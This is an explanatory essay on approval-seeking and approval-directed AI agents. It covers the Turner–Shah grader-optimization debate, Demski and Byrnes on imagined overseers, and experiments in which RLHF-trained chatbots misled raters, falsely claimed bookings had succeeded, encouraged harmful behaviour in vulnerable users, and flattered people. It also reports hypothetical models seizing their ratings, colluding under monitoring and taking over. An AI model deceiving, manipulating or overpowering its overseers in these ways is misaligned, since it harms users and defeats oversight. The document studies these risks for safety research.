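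In *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* (May 2026), from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, Alex Mallen agrees that models of this kind are safer than schemers but argues that they could still lead to catastrophe. Mallen uses "fitness-seeking" for a family of motives that centre on doing well in training and evaluations. The most immediate danger is work that looks good but isn't. A model that seeks high ratings has no reason to be careful where nobody can check, and Mallen thinks research on AI safety is especially hard to check. Researchers who make AI more capable, by contrast, can run a benchmark and see whether the score rises. If companies gave both kinds of research to approval-seekers, capabilities might advance much faster than the safety work needed to manage them.

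Carlsmith and Mallen disagree here mainly about how much safety research people can check. Carlsmith thinks much of the research people would want from AIs of roughly human ability might consist of straightforward experiments with checkable results. An approval-seeker's eagerness to score well would help with this work. On broader questions, such as whether a company's overall safety plan is sound, the model's overseers might get an impressive but wrong answer and have no way to tell.

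An approval-seeker's motives may also change while it is in use. Højmark and colleagues point out that a model that tracks a grader's approval has nothing to track when no grader is present. Mallen worries that such a model might reflect on what it wants and settle on a more ambitious goal. A copy with a long-term goal could then spread it to other copies through shared memory files, while a copy that cares only about its current rating would have little reason to spread anything.

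Approval is also easy to supply. Redwood Research suggests that developers could therefore "satiate" a model by giving it most of what it wants as long as it appears to cooperate. In the illustration above, a guaranteed ten would leave the model no reason to seize the ratings. The developers could do this only where they no longer needed the ratings to teach the model. But a rival company or another AI could also promise high ratings in return for help against the developers, and a model that cares only about its rating would have no loyalty to the developers that would make it refuse.

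Finally, a capable enough approval-seeker might still take control of its ratings by force, as Alex does. Mallen somewhat doubts that a desire for reward on one episode would lead a model to take over the world, because the desire is so modest. But leaving the reward to unpredictable people might come to look riskier than securing it by force. The case that approval-seekers are safer is therefore strongest for early models that cannot yet overpower their developers, which are the models Carlsmith mainly has in mind.

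### Other things training could teach a model to want

Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* (January 2026) had already argued that reward on the episode is one of several goals that would make a model do well in training. A model might instead care only about how strongly training will reinforce its current action, or about being the model developers choose to deploy. Mallen considers these goals plausible for much the same reasons as reward-seeking, since they are also simple and apply in every situation.

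In basic reinforcement learning, training reinforces each action according to its return, the γ-weighted sum of the rewards from that action on. A return-on-the-action seeker tries to maximise the return of its current action. If γ is 1 and training gives a single reward at the end of an episode, as is standard for language models, every action's return equals that reward, so this model behaves just like a reward-on-the-episode seeker.

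The two differ when actions receive different feedback. If the supervisor rated each day's entries separately and training used only that day's rating, the assistant could earn a high mark on Monday by leaving a mess for Tuesday. This selfishness would make the assistant less useful but might make it safer. A takeover would be nearly impossible with one action, and a longer attempt would require cooperation across a series of actions, each chosen for its own reward. Mallen is only slightly reassured by this, because an assistant that gained control of the rewards through some of its actions could reward the others while giving up little.

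A deployment influence-seeker wants to be the model that does the work after training, and will give up reward for that if necessary. In an honest test, it would turn down an easy reward of ten if taking it would lead the developers to replace it. Mallen expects such a model to behave well while the developers can still remove it, and thinks it is fairly likely to seize power once they cannot. It differs from a typical schemer mainly in its time horizon, since it cares about influence through the current deployment, while a schemer may plan for decades.

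These motives also affect how well a model could monitor another copy of itself. A reward-on-the-episode seeker would gain nothing by hiding the copy's misbehaviour and would risk a low rating for missing it. So it should report what it finds, at least until the copy's attacks become too subtle for the developers to recognise or the copy persuades it to stay silent. An influence-seeker might keep quiet, because a scandal could lead the developers to withdraw both copies.

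Attempts to remove approval-seekers could therefore make matters worse. If developers rejected every model that takes the bait in an honest test, they would remove the models that are easiest to recognise and keep any that seek deployment or long-term power, along with approval-seekers that have learned to distrust the test. Redwood Research expects commercial pressure to push companies towards this mistake, because a company that keeps detecting misalignment has to delay its product, train against the warning signs or release a model it knows is misaligned.

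Mallen treats all these types as idealised and expects real models to mix them. How much a minor motive matters depends on the situation. A slight desire for long-term power probably would not stop an approval-seeker from taking a large, immediate reward in an honest test, but it could lead the model to plant a security flaw if it gave up almost nothing by doing so.

### The approval-directed agent and the approval-seeker on paper

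Real models could also fall between the approval-seeker and the agent that Christiano proposed. Carlsmith notes that a reward-seeker might care about a hypothetical rating process rather than the actual one. For example, a model might want its behaviour in 2024 to be what the evaluators of 2023 would have rewarded, even though nobody will ever ask them. Such a model would have less reason to interfere with the people rating it now. Carlsmith is unsure what it would do and still worries that it might seek power.

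Redwood Research describes another mixed case, where a model sees itself as a helpful assistant but training has convinced it that users want whatever earns reward. It would mostly act like a reward-seeker, but it might behave better if someone persuaded it that the user wanted something else. It resembles an approval-directed agent that has badly misjudged what its overseer wants.

Christiano's proposal also has a borderline version, in which Arthur learns from examples. This Arthur predicts the ratings that are actually entered rather than those that would be given after careful thought, which brings it closer to an approval-seeker on the first point below. The table compares the two agents in their pure forms.

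| Point of comparison | Approval-directed agent | Approval-seeker |
|---|---|---|
| Rating it predicts | The one the overseer would give after considering the action at length, even if nobody ever asks for it | The one the overseer will actually give |
| Whose judgement counts | The overseer as he is when the agent chooses | The overseer as he will be when he gives the rating, including any change the model has made in him |
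| What it evaluates | One action at a time, with later consequences counting only as far as the overseer would count them | Everything that will follow from the action up to the end of the episode |
| Role of approval | A rule for choosing actions | An outcome that the model wants |
| Response to a chance to alter the overseer | Takes it only if the overseer, before any alteration, would rate that action highest on reflection | Takes it if it promises a higher rating than any other option |

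## The argument that maximising approval means deceiving the approver

An overseer can misjudge an action even if nobody has manipulated him and he has taken his time. In 2022, Alex Turner based an argument against approval-directed agents on such errors.

Turner considers AI designs with two parts, an actor that proposes plans and a grader that scores them. Suppose developers want an AI to make as many diamonds as possible. They build a grader that estimates how many diamonds a plan will produce, and train an actor to find the plans that the grader scores highest. If the training works perfectly, the actor's goal is a high score. A good plan for making diamonds will score well, but a useless plan that the grader mistakenly scores higher serves that goal better. The actor therefore has a reason to search for the grader's mistakes, whatever the grader is meant to measure. Turner calls this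 grader-optimization.

The actor looks for these mistakes because it is doing what its developers trained it to do, so they must make the grader strong enough to withstand an opponent they built themselves. Turner, borrowing a comparison from earlier writing on AI safety, points out that nobody designs a toaster with a part that heats the bread and a tiny refrigerator that cools it down again.

Turner illustrates the alternative with a mother whose son has been neglecting school. In one version, she makes the boy care about working hard and behaving well. In the other, she makes him care about doing whatever she would evaluate as working hard and behaving well. Turner calls the first boy value-child and the second evaluation-child.

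At first, both boys study. Then evaluation-child learns more about how his mother judges plans. She has a crush on his gym teacher and unconsciously rates plans higher when they involve the teacher, so the boy studies a little less and spends more time near the gym. Much later, when he is much smarter, he works out that if he scribbles certain symbols on a blackboard and tilts his head at 63 degrees, his model of his mother returns a rating of ten million instead of the usual eight or nine. Value-child has no reason to make the scribbles, because making them isn't hard work.

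### How a wider search finds bigger mistakes

Turner connects the parable to a statistical effect called the optimizer's curse. A plan's score is S(p) = V(p) + e(p), where V is the plan's true quality and e is the grader's error. An agent that picks the plan with the highest score favours plans with a high e as well as plans with a high V. If all plans were equally good and the errors were normally distributed with a standard deviation of one point, the grader would overrate the winner by an average of about 1.5 points when the agent compared 10 plans, 3.2 points for 1,000 plans and 4.9 points for a million.

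Errors of this size would be tolerable. If the plans' true quality varied as much as the errors, and independently of them, on average half of the winning plan's lead would be real, and a wider search would still find better plans. Turner's conclusion depends on rare, enormous errors, like the rating of ten million. If one plan in a million has such an error in its rating, an agent that considers 1,000 random plans has about a 0.1% chance of finding one. An agent that considers ten million will almost certainly find one and prefer it to every honest plan. Evaluation-child would find one sooner, because he studies his mother's judgement to learn where it fails.

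A statistician can correct for the curse by discounting very high scores. The correction depends on assumptions about how good plans usually are and how large the scoring errors tend to be. If those assumptions are badly wrong for some plans, a wide enough search will find those plans.

Turner doesn't think simpler goals would help. He expects a superintelligent actor that can search a large space of real-world plans to exploit a grader that scores plans on planting flowers or petting dogs, just as it would exploit one that scores them on human values. He concludes that the fault lies more in the design than in the complexity of human values.

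Turner also rejects several proposed fixes. One is to improve the grader as the actor improves, because checking a plan is supposedly easier than inventing one. Turner answers that this stops being true when the inventor knows how the checker works and designs plans to fool it. Another is to cap the score at 1 so that no freak plan can outscore a good one, but he expects many bad plans to reach the cap too. He was about 95% confident that nobody would train a grader that is secure against an equally intelligent actor, and about 90% confident that nobody would manage it even with a grader reasonably smarter than the actor.

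Value-child can make serious mistakes too. A commenter imagined him reading popular neuroscience, deciding that surgery would make him more hardworking and dying after a friend operated on him. Turner agreed that something like this could happen, but he thinks value-child does not want to be wrong, because a botched operation leads to less hard work. If value-child can reflect on his own thinking, he has a reason to avoid thinking that is likely to mislead him, while evaluation-child has a reason to pursue it.

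### An overseer whom nobody has touched

Christiano's agent fits this pattern if Arthur is the actor and the rating Hugh would give on reflection is the grader. The rating is hypothetical, so Arthur can't raise it by editing a database or putting Hugh in a better mood, but Turner's argument doesn't require Arthur to do either. He writes that the grading rule could be how highly Albert Einstein would rate a plan if he thought about it for a while. Einstein is dead, so no AI can bribe or threaten him, but there could still be a plan that he would misjudge.

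The same problem can arise in the firm with the missing invoices. The assistant in that story had two options, but a real one could word its report in millions of ways, each of which is a separate action. Suppose that after an afternoon with the statements, the supervisor would give most honest wordings an eight. She would give one misleading wording a nine, because she would still take the missing invoices for ordinary delays in the post. An agent that takes the action with the highest considered rating sends the misleading report, without having changed her judgement.

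Turner acknowledges that approval-directed agents search through fewer options than agents that compare whole plans. Ten options at each of ten steps make ten billion possible plans, but Hugh has to rate only ten options at a time. Turner expects misleading inputs to be a fairly mild problem with so few actions. If an action can be a three-paragraph English text, however, he expects a smart approval-directed agent to find and exploit seriously misleading ones. A 10,000-word vocabulary allows 10⁸⁰⁰ texts of 200 words, nearly all of them nonsense. Language models choose from a set like this whenever they write a response.

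Turner therefore disagrees with Christiano about what happens when Arthur is smarter than Hugh expects. In his 2014 essay, Christiano wrote that the only problem would be that Arthur could not use all of his intelligence to devise excellent plans, and that people could fix this by trial and error. On Turner's account, Arthur would use the extra intelligence to find the actions that Hugh overrates.

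A reader of Christiano's essay had raised a similar objection, involving a computer with unlimited computing power and an atom-by-atom scan of Hugh. For each action Arthur could take, the computer shows a simulated Hugh a detailed description and gives him a dial to record his approval. It then takes the action with the highest reading. The reader predicted that this search would find a sequence of actions that brainwashed the simulated Hugh into approving of it.

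Christiano replied that the search would find a brainwashing sequence only if Hugh rated whole sequences of actions. If Hugh rates one action at a time, the search can only look for single actions he would approve of. This helps when each action is small, such as one chess move, but much less when a single action can be an essay.

He also pointed out that the sequence would do harm when described to Hugh, but might not have any bad effect when carried out. A string of hypnotic nonsense might be harmless if the agent only printed it. But Turner describes a plan that would be dangerous both to consider and to carry out. Evaluation-child writes a program for a superintelligent AI, with instructions to persuade his mother to give the plan the highest possible rating. In his model, she considers what the AI would say and is persuaded. He then runs the program, which releases the AI into the world.

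Christiano's main answer is that Hugh should be smarter than the process that proposes the actions, which iterated amplification is supposed to achieve. He concedes that even a stupid process will propose actions that Hugh misjudges if it searches for long enough, and he relies on internal approval-direction to stop Arthur from searching for them. Turner's 90% estimate directly challenges the idea that a smarter overseer would be enough.

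An overseer could avoid exploitation completely by being strict. One commenter suggested that an ideal overseer might give a 1 to a single program he knew to be good and a 0 to everything else. Turner accepts that nothing can exploit a list of a few approved plans, but he thinks the protection disappears once the overseer wants results he could not have produced himself. Each unfamiliar chess move that Hugh is willing to approve therefore makes Arthur more useful but also gives it another chance to mislead him.

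### Shah's reply: compare designs with equal errors

Rohin Shah, another AI safety researcher, thought Turner had identified an important risk but disagreed that developers should abandon these designs. According to Shah, nearly every promising proposal takes information about what is good from people and uses it to select what an AI does. If something goes slightly wrong, the process selects strongly for the wrong thing. The error lies in the evaluator if the agent maximises evaluations, or in the agent's values if it has its own.

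Turner's parable compares a mother who makes mistakes with a boy whose values are exactly right. Shah asks what would happen if the mother's method of instilling values were also imperfect. The mother might produce "almost-value-child", who values challenging things that require hard work. He enrols in harder and harder courses, and his grades keep falling.

The diamond-making AI could go wrong in the same way. Suppose that during training it holds a picture of diamonds up to its camera, and its developers reward it because they think the diamonds are real. That reward may teach it to value pictures of diamonds. If they instead reward it for thinking about pretty, transparent rocks, it may eventually fill the universe with clear quartz. The AI isn't trying to fool a grader in either case, but people still end up without diamonds.

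Turner replied that values do not have to be perfect. If one diamond fanatic prefers pink stones and another prefers white, he expects superintelligent versions of both to make diamonds. He thinks of a value as a large collection of habits that influence decisions in particular situations. Someone who loves sweets will still love them after losing a few of these habits, such as salivating at the word "candy". He thinks a grader has much less room for error, because one plan with a hugely inflated score is enough to ruin the outcome.

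Shah was worried about training that instils a different value from the start, as with the pictures. He did not dispute that a value can survive the loss of a few habits. He also argued that a grader can be wrong about some conceivable plans, as long as the agent it judges can't exploit its mistakes.

Shah had a more capable grader in mind than Turner did. If an AI proposes to make a DNA sequence and release it into a pond, a grader that sees only this plan may be unable to tell what the sequence does. Shah would let the grader see all the reasoning behind the plan, and perhaps the AI's entire training history. He would also want the grader to reject any plan that made the AI much more intelligent without improving the grader to match.

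Another participant in the discussion defended Turner by arguing that developers have to get more things right to get diamonds from a grader-optimizer than from an agent that values diamonds. With a grader-optimizer, they must make the agent care about the grader's scores and build a grader that the agent can't exploit, whereas the other agent only requires them to instil the value. Shah answered that two small errors may be better than one large one. Developers also need reliable grading during training to instil the right value, or they will reward the pictures.

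The two kinds of agent still differ in how long they need reliable grading. An agent with the right values could do without graders after training, whereas an agent that maximises evaluations needs a grader that can judge every plan it ever considers, including plans it invents after becoming much smarter. Shah doubts that this gives the first agent much of an advantage, because many people would damage themselves if they could edit their own brains, and an AI that values diamonds might ruin its values while trying to improve itself.

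One advantage of a grader is that it can change its mind. Developers who are unsure whether they want diamonds or sapphires have to choose one before they can instil it as a value, but an overseer who is still rating the agent's actions can give the highest rating to actions that help him decide. This is close to Christiano's point about lock-in, though for Turner the flexibility helps only if the overseer's ratings mean what they appear to mean.

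### How the debate ended

Shah and Turner also disagreed about which agents are grader-optimizers. Turner says that a person who thinks of a few plans and picks the one that seems best is not a grader-optimizer. That person uses their judgement to choose a plan, whereas a grader-optimizer plans in order to get a favourable judgement.

To show what he meant, Turner sketched a program for an agent that values diamonds. It starts with an empty plan, generates five changes at a time and adopts one if it predicts the change will lead to more diamonds. Shah thought this looked like an ordinary search for the plan with the highest score. He asked for a definition that would count approval-directed agents as grader-optimizers, exclude Turner's program and explain why only grader-optimizers were likely to end in disaster. Turner admitted he was still somewhat confused about exactly where to draw the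 line.

Turner's best answer was that training shapes which plans an agent thinks of. An agent rewarded for getting high scores from a grader will have learned tricks for getting them, so it will think of plans like studying how the grader works. An agent rewarded for collecting diamonds will mostly think about diamonds. It may stumble on a plan that fools its own judgement, but it has no habit of looking for one. Shah agreed with this description but objected that each agent's safety then depends on what its training rewarded, which Turner's comparison had left out.

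Near the end of the exchange, Turner summarised how difficult he thought each of them found the two designs:

| Task | Design | Turner's view | Shah's view, as Turner understood it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Giving the agent the intended kind of motivation | Maximises evaluations | Very, very hard | Hard |
| Giving the agent the intended kind of motivation | Acts on its own values | Moderate to hard | Hard |
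| Getting good results once it has that motivation | Maximises evaluations | Extremely hard | Very hard |
| Getting good results once it has that motivation | Acts on its own values | Hard | Hard |

Turner also suggested that he and Shah now agreed that approval-directed agents are grader-optimizers for some idealised function of human approval. Shah said he did not think he agreed, and that he had no coherent concept that would include approval-directed agents and exclude Turner's program.

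The argument is strongest against an agent that compares every possible action and takes the one with the highest predicted approval. If any action fools the overseer's considered judgement badly enough, that agent will choose it, however it was trained. A real approval-directed agent would consider a limited number of actions, as Turner's diamond agent does. Turner's argument alone does not settle whether such an agent would deceive its overseer, because that depends on how it comes up with those actions.

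### Experiments with misled raters

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested a related prediction in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, that training a model to get high ratings will teach it to exploit the people who give them. They used ordinary reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), with no instructions or rewards designed to encourage deception. In one task, a model read a long passage, chose between two answers to a question about it and argued for its choice. In the other, it wrote a program to solve a problem.

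The researchers used two rewards for the reading task. One came from a model that imitated evaluators who had judged answers and arguments without a time limit. The other came from a model trained on the preferences of visitors to ChatbotArena, a website where people compare the responses of two chatbots. For programming, the reward depended on whether a program passed the two simplest tests for the problem. The researchers chose this rule because their evaluators usually wrote only a few simple tests.

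They then asked people to judge outputs from before and after the training, on 250 questions for each task. The 35 evaluators in the reading task had three minutes per question, and the 10 students in the programming task had ten minutes per program. All earned more for correct judgements. The last column of the table covers only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training.

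| Task and training reward | Change in how often evaluators approved | Evaluators' error rate, before and after | Wrong outputs that evaluators approved, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, imitation of evaluators without a time limit | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, ChatbotArena preferences | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming, two simple tests | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | Up 18.3 points |

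The models became considerably more convincing but hardly more accurate. In the reading task, they invented or cherry-picked evidence and argued consistently for false conclusions. In programming, they wrote code that was harder to read and contained fewer of the common mistakes that people look for. Wen and colleagues also tried a probe, a tool that detects signs of faulty work in a model's internal activity. It had almost perfectly recognised flawed programs from a model that other researchers had deliberately trained to write them, but here it did no better than chance.

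These results show that people who had no contact with the model during training can misjudge its work more often afterwards. However, the evaluators were under time pressure, and in the reading task the study compared their judgements with answers chosen by a group of three to five people with no time limit. An agent that accurately predicted that group's judgement would have given the right answers. The experiment therefore shows the danger of training on what people approve of in three minutes, but it does not show how well a search could fool people without a time limit.

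One of the rewards in the reading task imitated evaluators who had no time limit, and the model trained on it still became more misleading. But that model was optimising an imitation of the evaluators' judgement, and the imitation may contain mistakes that the evaluators would not make. Christiano's proposal has the same problem even if Hugh's considered judgement is excellent, because Arthur also has to work from a prediction of that judgement.

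Users are often easier to please than paid evaluators. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small chatbot from Meta, on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, with other language models simulating the users. The chatbot had already had safety training and its behaviour was almost entirely acceptable at the start, but harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds.

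In one setting, the chatbot tried to book a ticket and the booking tool returned an error. The user could not see the error and tended to give a bad rating if the chatbot mentioned it. The chatbot learned to claim that the booking had succeeded, to carry on as if there had been no error, or to ask whether the user really wanted to travel in such weather. In another setting, users told a therapy chatbot that they wanted to do something harmful, such as take drugs, and rewarded it for encouraging them. The chatbot learned to encourage them and even to advise them on how to do it.

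Most people who talk to a therapist would not reward that kind of encouragement, so Williams and colleagues also trained the chatbot with a mixture of users. Some had background descriptions suggesting they were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot, and these users rewarded harmful encouragement, while the rest seemed independent and did not. Even when only 2% of users were in the first group, the chatbot learned to recognise them and give them harmful encouragement while treating everyone else properly. An overseer who checked a random sample of conversations would see good behaviour in almost all of them.

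The researchers tried two remedies. Adding safety examples throughout training did little to reduce the harmful behaviour, though it improved the chatbot's results on safety tests. Using other language models to remove problematic conversations from the training data worked somewhat better, but the chatbot sometimes learned subtler forms of manipulation instead. Both the chatbot and its users were simple by current standards, and the researchers describe some of the feedback as unrealistic. The 2% finding makes these limitations less of a weakness, because it shows that a few users who reward the wrong thing are enough for training to produce the harmful behaviour.

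Neither experiment shows that a model wanted approval. Like the boat-racing agent, the models could have learned what earned reward without considering ratings. The training rewarded whatever the raters failed to notice, the same kind of error as in Shah's example of developers rewarding pictures of diamonds. This error can affect any agent trained on fallible ratings, including one meant to develop good values of its own.

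A similar failure reached the public in April 2025, when OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. The new version flattered users, endorsed their doubts and anger, and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI began to withdraw it within days. OpenAI later said that it had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It believed that this and other changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had kept flattery in check. Before the release, some expert testers had said that the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but a small user trial had gone well. OpenAI released the update because of the users' reactions and later called that the wrong decision.

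## An imagined overseer inside the agent's own planning

The people in these experiments rated each answer after reading it, when it could already have misled them. Christiano's proposal may be easier to defend if the judgement comes earlier, while the agent is still choosing what to do. In *Stable Pointers to Value II* (2018), the AI safety researcher Abram Demski presents approval-direction this way, as an extension of an older solution to a simpler problem.

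### Judging a plan before carrying it out

The simpler problem is wireheading, a form of tampering in which an agent raises its own score directly, named after the idea of stimulating the brain's pleasure centres through a wire. Suppose the accounting assistant's built-in utility function, a program that scores outcomes, gives one point for each payment matched to the right invoice. The assistant could earn 1,000 points by working all year, or it could edit the program to report a million points without matching any payments. An agent that chooses whichever action it predicts will make the program report the highest score will edit the program.

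An observation-utility agent instead applies the current program to the expected results of each plan. Working all year would produce 1,000 correct matches, so it scores 1,000. Editing the program would produce none, so it scores 0, whatever the edited version would report. This solves what Demski calls the easy problem of wireheading. In *Act-based approval-directed agents, for IDA skeptics*, Steven Byrnes traces the solution back through Daniel Dewey in 2011 to Nick Hay in 2005, and notes that Everitt, Hutter and colleagues later analysed it in detail as "current-RF optimization" (RF stands for reward function).

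This solution requires a program that measures what people want. Designers usually can't write one, so they may have the program measure how much a person likes the results. The assistant can then get a high score by manipulating the person, without editing the program. For example, if the program measures a user's satisfaction, even the unedited version gives a high score to a plan that gets him addicted to games, because he will be satisfied afterwards. Demski calls this the hard problem of wireheading, and it covers every way of manipulating or deceiving the person.

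An approval-directed agent applies the same solution, with the person in place of the program. It considers what the user, as he is now, would think of a plan to get him hooked on games. He would hate it, so the plan gets a low score, even though he would praise the results later.

| Source of the score | Agent that tries to get a high score later | Agent that scores the plan now |
|---|---|---|
| A program inside the agent | Edits the program | Leaves the program alone, because the unedited program gives the edit a low score |
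| A person's judgement | Manipulates or deceives the person | Leaves the person alone, because he disapproves of the plan to manipulate him |

Byrnes finds the parallel promising in theory, but he says only that a plan to brainwash someone will "generally" get a low score from that person. The low score depends on the user recognising the plan as brainwashing. Moving the evaluation earlier protects the user from plans that would change his mind, but not from plans he already misjudges, which are the kind Turner's grader-optimizer searches for.

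### A copy of the overseer

An agent can run its own program on every plan it considers, but it can't consult a person that often. Byrnes points out that a person considers several plans a second on an ordinary day, or millions a year, and that AI systems would have to do the work of a great many people to make much difference to the world. Their overseer might have to judge billions or trillions of plans. The plans would also be expressed in terms of the AI's own model of the world, which people may be unable to read. The agent therefore has to consult a learned model of its overseer instead, and both Demski and Byrnes ask how far anyone could trust that model.

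Demski describes a related way such a model could go wrong even if nobody made a mistake in training it. Developers want to teach an AI to build bridges, so they show it examples that people have labelled as bridge-building or not. If the AI learns to recognise bridge-building from camera images, it can meet its goal by playing a video of bridge-building in front of the camera. Developers can label examples of this trick "not bridge-building", but they can't anticipate every trick.

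A better design first learns how the physical world works and then learns which physical situations count as bridge-building. This AI might reject the video because it involves no bridge. But people still had to label the examples, so the AI could learn that "bridge-building" means "the situations that people labelled as bridge-building during my training". This fits the examples at least as well as the intended meaning, and further examples can't rule it out, because that would require developers to give the same example both labels.

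A learned overseer has a similar problem. If developers train it on the ratings that the bookkeeping supervisor entered, a model of what she enters will fit the data at least as well as a model of what she would think on reflection, and better where the two differ, as they do over the made-up invoice numbers. The agent would then consult a model of her that approves of the falsified books, and would deceive her without wanting to.

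Demski suggests asking people to judge invented cases too, including some set in imaginary worlds where nobody is labelling anything. He isn't sure exactly how this should work. The AI would also have to explain its models in terms people understand, which he considers a large, separate problem.

Even a perfect copy of the overseer would share his ignorance, which limits an agent that consults the copy while planning. Such an agent needs an opinion before there is any result to show, whereas an agent that seeks the overseer's approval afterward can use knowledge he lacks and show him the finished product. Byrnes imagines an AI trying to invent futuristic nanotechnology that must decide whether to explore "metastable covalent plasma flux resonances". The overseer has no idea what that means, so a faithful copy of him can't say whether it is worth trying. Demski raised a broader form of this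 worry by asking how approval-directed agents could compete with systems that plan ahead.

Christiano's answer in *Approval directed agents* was to make the overseer more capable along with the agent, but Byrnes doesn't think the training methods based on that idea would work. A commenter on Byrnes's post suggested rewarding the AI when its simulated overseer understands its explanations. The AI must have built the strange concept out of other concepts, so it could teach the overseer those first. If the explanation failed, he could reject the plan as nonsense. This would help with ideas that a person can learn, but it would also reward explanations for seeming clear to the overseer, and a misleading explanation can seem clearer than a correct one.

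### Pride and the admired mentor

Byrnes does not solve either difficulty. He argues instead that people already have something like an overseer inside their planning. His example is a man who takes pride in his honesty and greatly admires a mentor who prizes honesty. The man would love to hear the mentor praise him. He may be sure he could trick the mentor into thinking him honest, and if the trick worked, the mentor would be impressed. But while considering the trick, he imagines what the mentor would think of it, and the imagined mentor is appalled. That makes the plan feel bad, so he doesn't carry it out.

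The trick works on the real mentor because he would see only its results. The imagined mentor knows whatever the man knows about the plan, including that it is meant to deceive. The imagined mentor's judgement is therefore like the rating the supervisor would give after an afternoon with the bank statements, while the real mentor's praise is like the rating she enters from the summary page. The protection is limited by the man's own understanding, so if he has persuaded himself that a misleading statement is honest, the imagined mentor will probably agree.

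Byrnes adds two qualifications. The man only has to believe that his mentor values honesty, and he may be wrong about that. The imagined disapproval is also only one consideration, so the man may still go through with the trick if he has strong enough reasons.

To explain the example, Byrnes views the brain as a reinforcement learner with a built-in reward function, which makes pain bad and eating when hungry good. He proposes that this function includes a component called "Approval Reward". He describes how it works in *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives*, a follow-up from later in 2026. A person gets a reward when someone they like or admire feels good while thinking about them, and a penalty when that someone feels bad. The effect then generalises, so merely imagining the other person's reaction brings some of the same pleasure or discomfort. In time the man feels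 good whenever he thinks of himself as honest, and this feeling is pride.

The timing of the reward makes the difference in the mentor example. If the man felt good only when the mentor praised him, a successful trick would feel as good as honesty. Because he also reacts to the thought of tricking the mentor, he can reject the plan before he carries it out. This account of the brain is a hypothesis. Byrnes has proposed a circuit that could produce these rewards, but he describes the proposal as a sketch.

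The analogy is meant to show that this motivation is compatible with general intelligence. People can pursue difficult goals in a complicated world, and some of them refuse to deceive a person whose good opinion they want. Byrnes hopes that something similar could work in "brain-like AGI", a hypothetical AI that would learn and plan much as he thinks people do. The AI would take the place of the proud man, and a human supervisor that of the mentor. Honesty would probably become a broader set of virtues, including loyalty, obedience and integrity.

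Byrnes says he doesn't know whether this could lead to safe AI, or whether it could solve the two difficulties with a learned overseer. In the comments he says he has no plan for making AI safe. He studies human motives to learn how motivation works, and he expects any useful design might look quite different from a person. He compares this to the Wright brothers, who learned a lot from soaring birds but built a plane that didn't look like a bird.

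### What could correct an imagined mentor

The most serious objection in the discussion of Byrnes's post is that nothing corrects an imagined approver. Byrnes had said that people can also be guided by what Jesus or a cartoon character would think of them. A commenter asked what would happen if the imagined approval drifted away from what was actually good. A cartoon character can't object when someone misunderstands its values, as a living mentor could.

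The commenter also doubted that imagined approval motivates much difficult work. They couldn't think of anyone in philosophy or long-term strategy who mainly wanted the approval of fictional or historical figures. People in those fields seemed to want approval from one another. Byrnes replied that he isn't interested in what people mainly do. If a few people sometimes act on their self-image, brains can do it, and he can try to find out how. He believes that some people act this way even when they are confident that nobody will ever find out, or that the people they care about most will despise them for it.

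That reply defends the claim that such motives exist, but it doesn't address drift. A dilemma in Byrnes's follow-up suggests that drift is hard to avoid. If developers keep correcting an AI's sense of what is honest with new labelled examples, new technology will eventually create situations where the labels no longer match what the developers intended, and the AI will learn from those bad labels too. If they stop correcting it, the world and the AI's understanding will keep changing until its old reactions no longer mean what they used to. Both options seem unacceptable to Byrnes, although he thinks he has been too quick to rule out approaches for this reason.

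A man who is guided by an imagined mentor, but never hears from the real one, may follow an outdated version of him. If he does learn from the real mentor's reactions, he also learns from the ones the mentor has when someone has fooled the mentor.

Another commenter wondered whether the proud man was really worried about his future relations with his mentor, who might discover the trick and turn against him. If so, he would be imagining his mentor to predict the real one's anger, and an AI certain it would not be caught would have no reason to listen to an imagined mentor. In the follow-up, Byrnes presents this worry as a debate between a pessimist and an optimist, using his own honesty as the example. When he is tempted to lie, he pictures himself getting caught and feeling ashamed. The pessimist says that a superintelligent AI could think of lies with no realistic chance of discovery, and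 then nothing would stop it from telling them.

The pessimist also argues that people go wrong when they lack social contact or have unchecked power over others. The optimist's counterexample is Lee Kuan Yew, who held great power for 30 years and, in the optimist's view, stayed fairly sane and humble. The optimist then looks at Byrnes's own honesty. Byrnes worries about getting caught even in lies that the other person wouldn't much mind, but he is hardly bothered by disagreeing with people in public when he is confident he is right, even if they will think less of him. This pattern fits pride in being honest and correct better than fear of disapproval.

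Byrnes concludes that this kind of pride could survive an extreme imbalance of power, but only in certain kinds of mind. The evidence is thin because it consists largely of one man's observations of himself, and even Lee did not have absolute power.

Two further objections concern differences between people and AI systems. The commenter who raised the problem of drift suggested that some people may do good partly because their intelligence is limited. Developers can't rely on that limit, because somebody will copy the design and remove it. Another reader asked what would happen if an AI came to want approval from the many copies of itself instead of from people. Byrnes's follow-up partly answers this by suggesting that developers, unlike the parents of teenagers, could choose whom the AI admires. They could use software that recognises particular people on video and let only those people's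 reactions count.

### Pride and status-seeking

In Byrnes's account, Approval Reward also produces pride in one's own virtues and an ordinary desire for status. The desire for status is close to approval-seeking, since it aims at what people will think in the future. Byrnes's pessimist expects that a superintelligent AI with this desire would brainwash people into adoring it, then alter their brains so that they could adore it even more. When a person is guided by an imagined cartoon character instead, there is no real overseer to brainwash.

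The two motives can therefore lead to opposite actions, as when a man gives up status by telling an unpopular truth out of pride. This supports the idea that an agent could be guided by approval without trying to obtain it, but it doesn't show that developers could produce the first motive without the second.

Byrnes describes two ways that people come to take pride in something. In the "person-first" way, Bob becomes a proud wine connoisseur because his friends and favourite celebrities admire wine connoisseurs. In the "desire-first" way, Bob already loves wine, comes to admire other people who love it, and then feels proud to be like them.

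The man with the honest mentor seems to have become proud in the person-first way, which Byrnes now doubts would work well for AI. An AI that learns from an overseer's reactions will tend to learn to come across well to him, because he expressed approval every time he approved of an action, but not all of those actions were honest. Seeming honest is also easier to learn than being honest, because how the AI comes across immediately affects the overseer's reaction. Byrnes expects this to produce an AI with a conventional desire for status, which would lie, cheat and steal to get approval.

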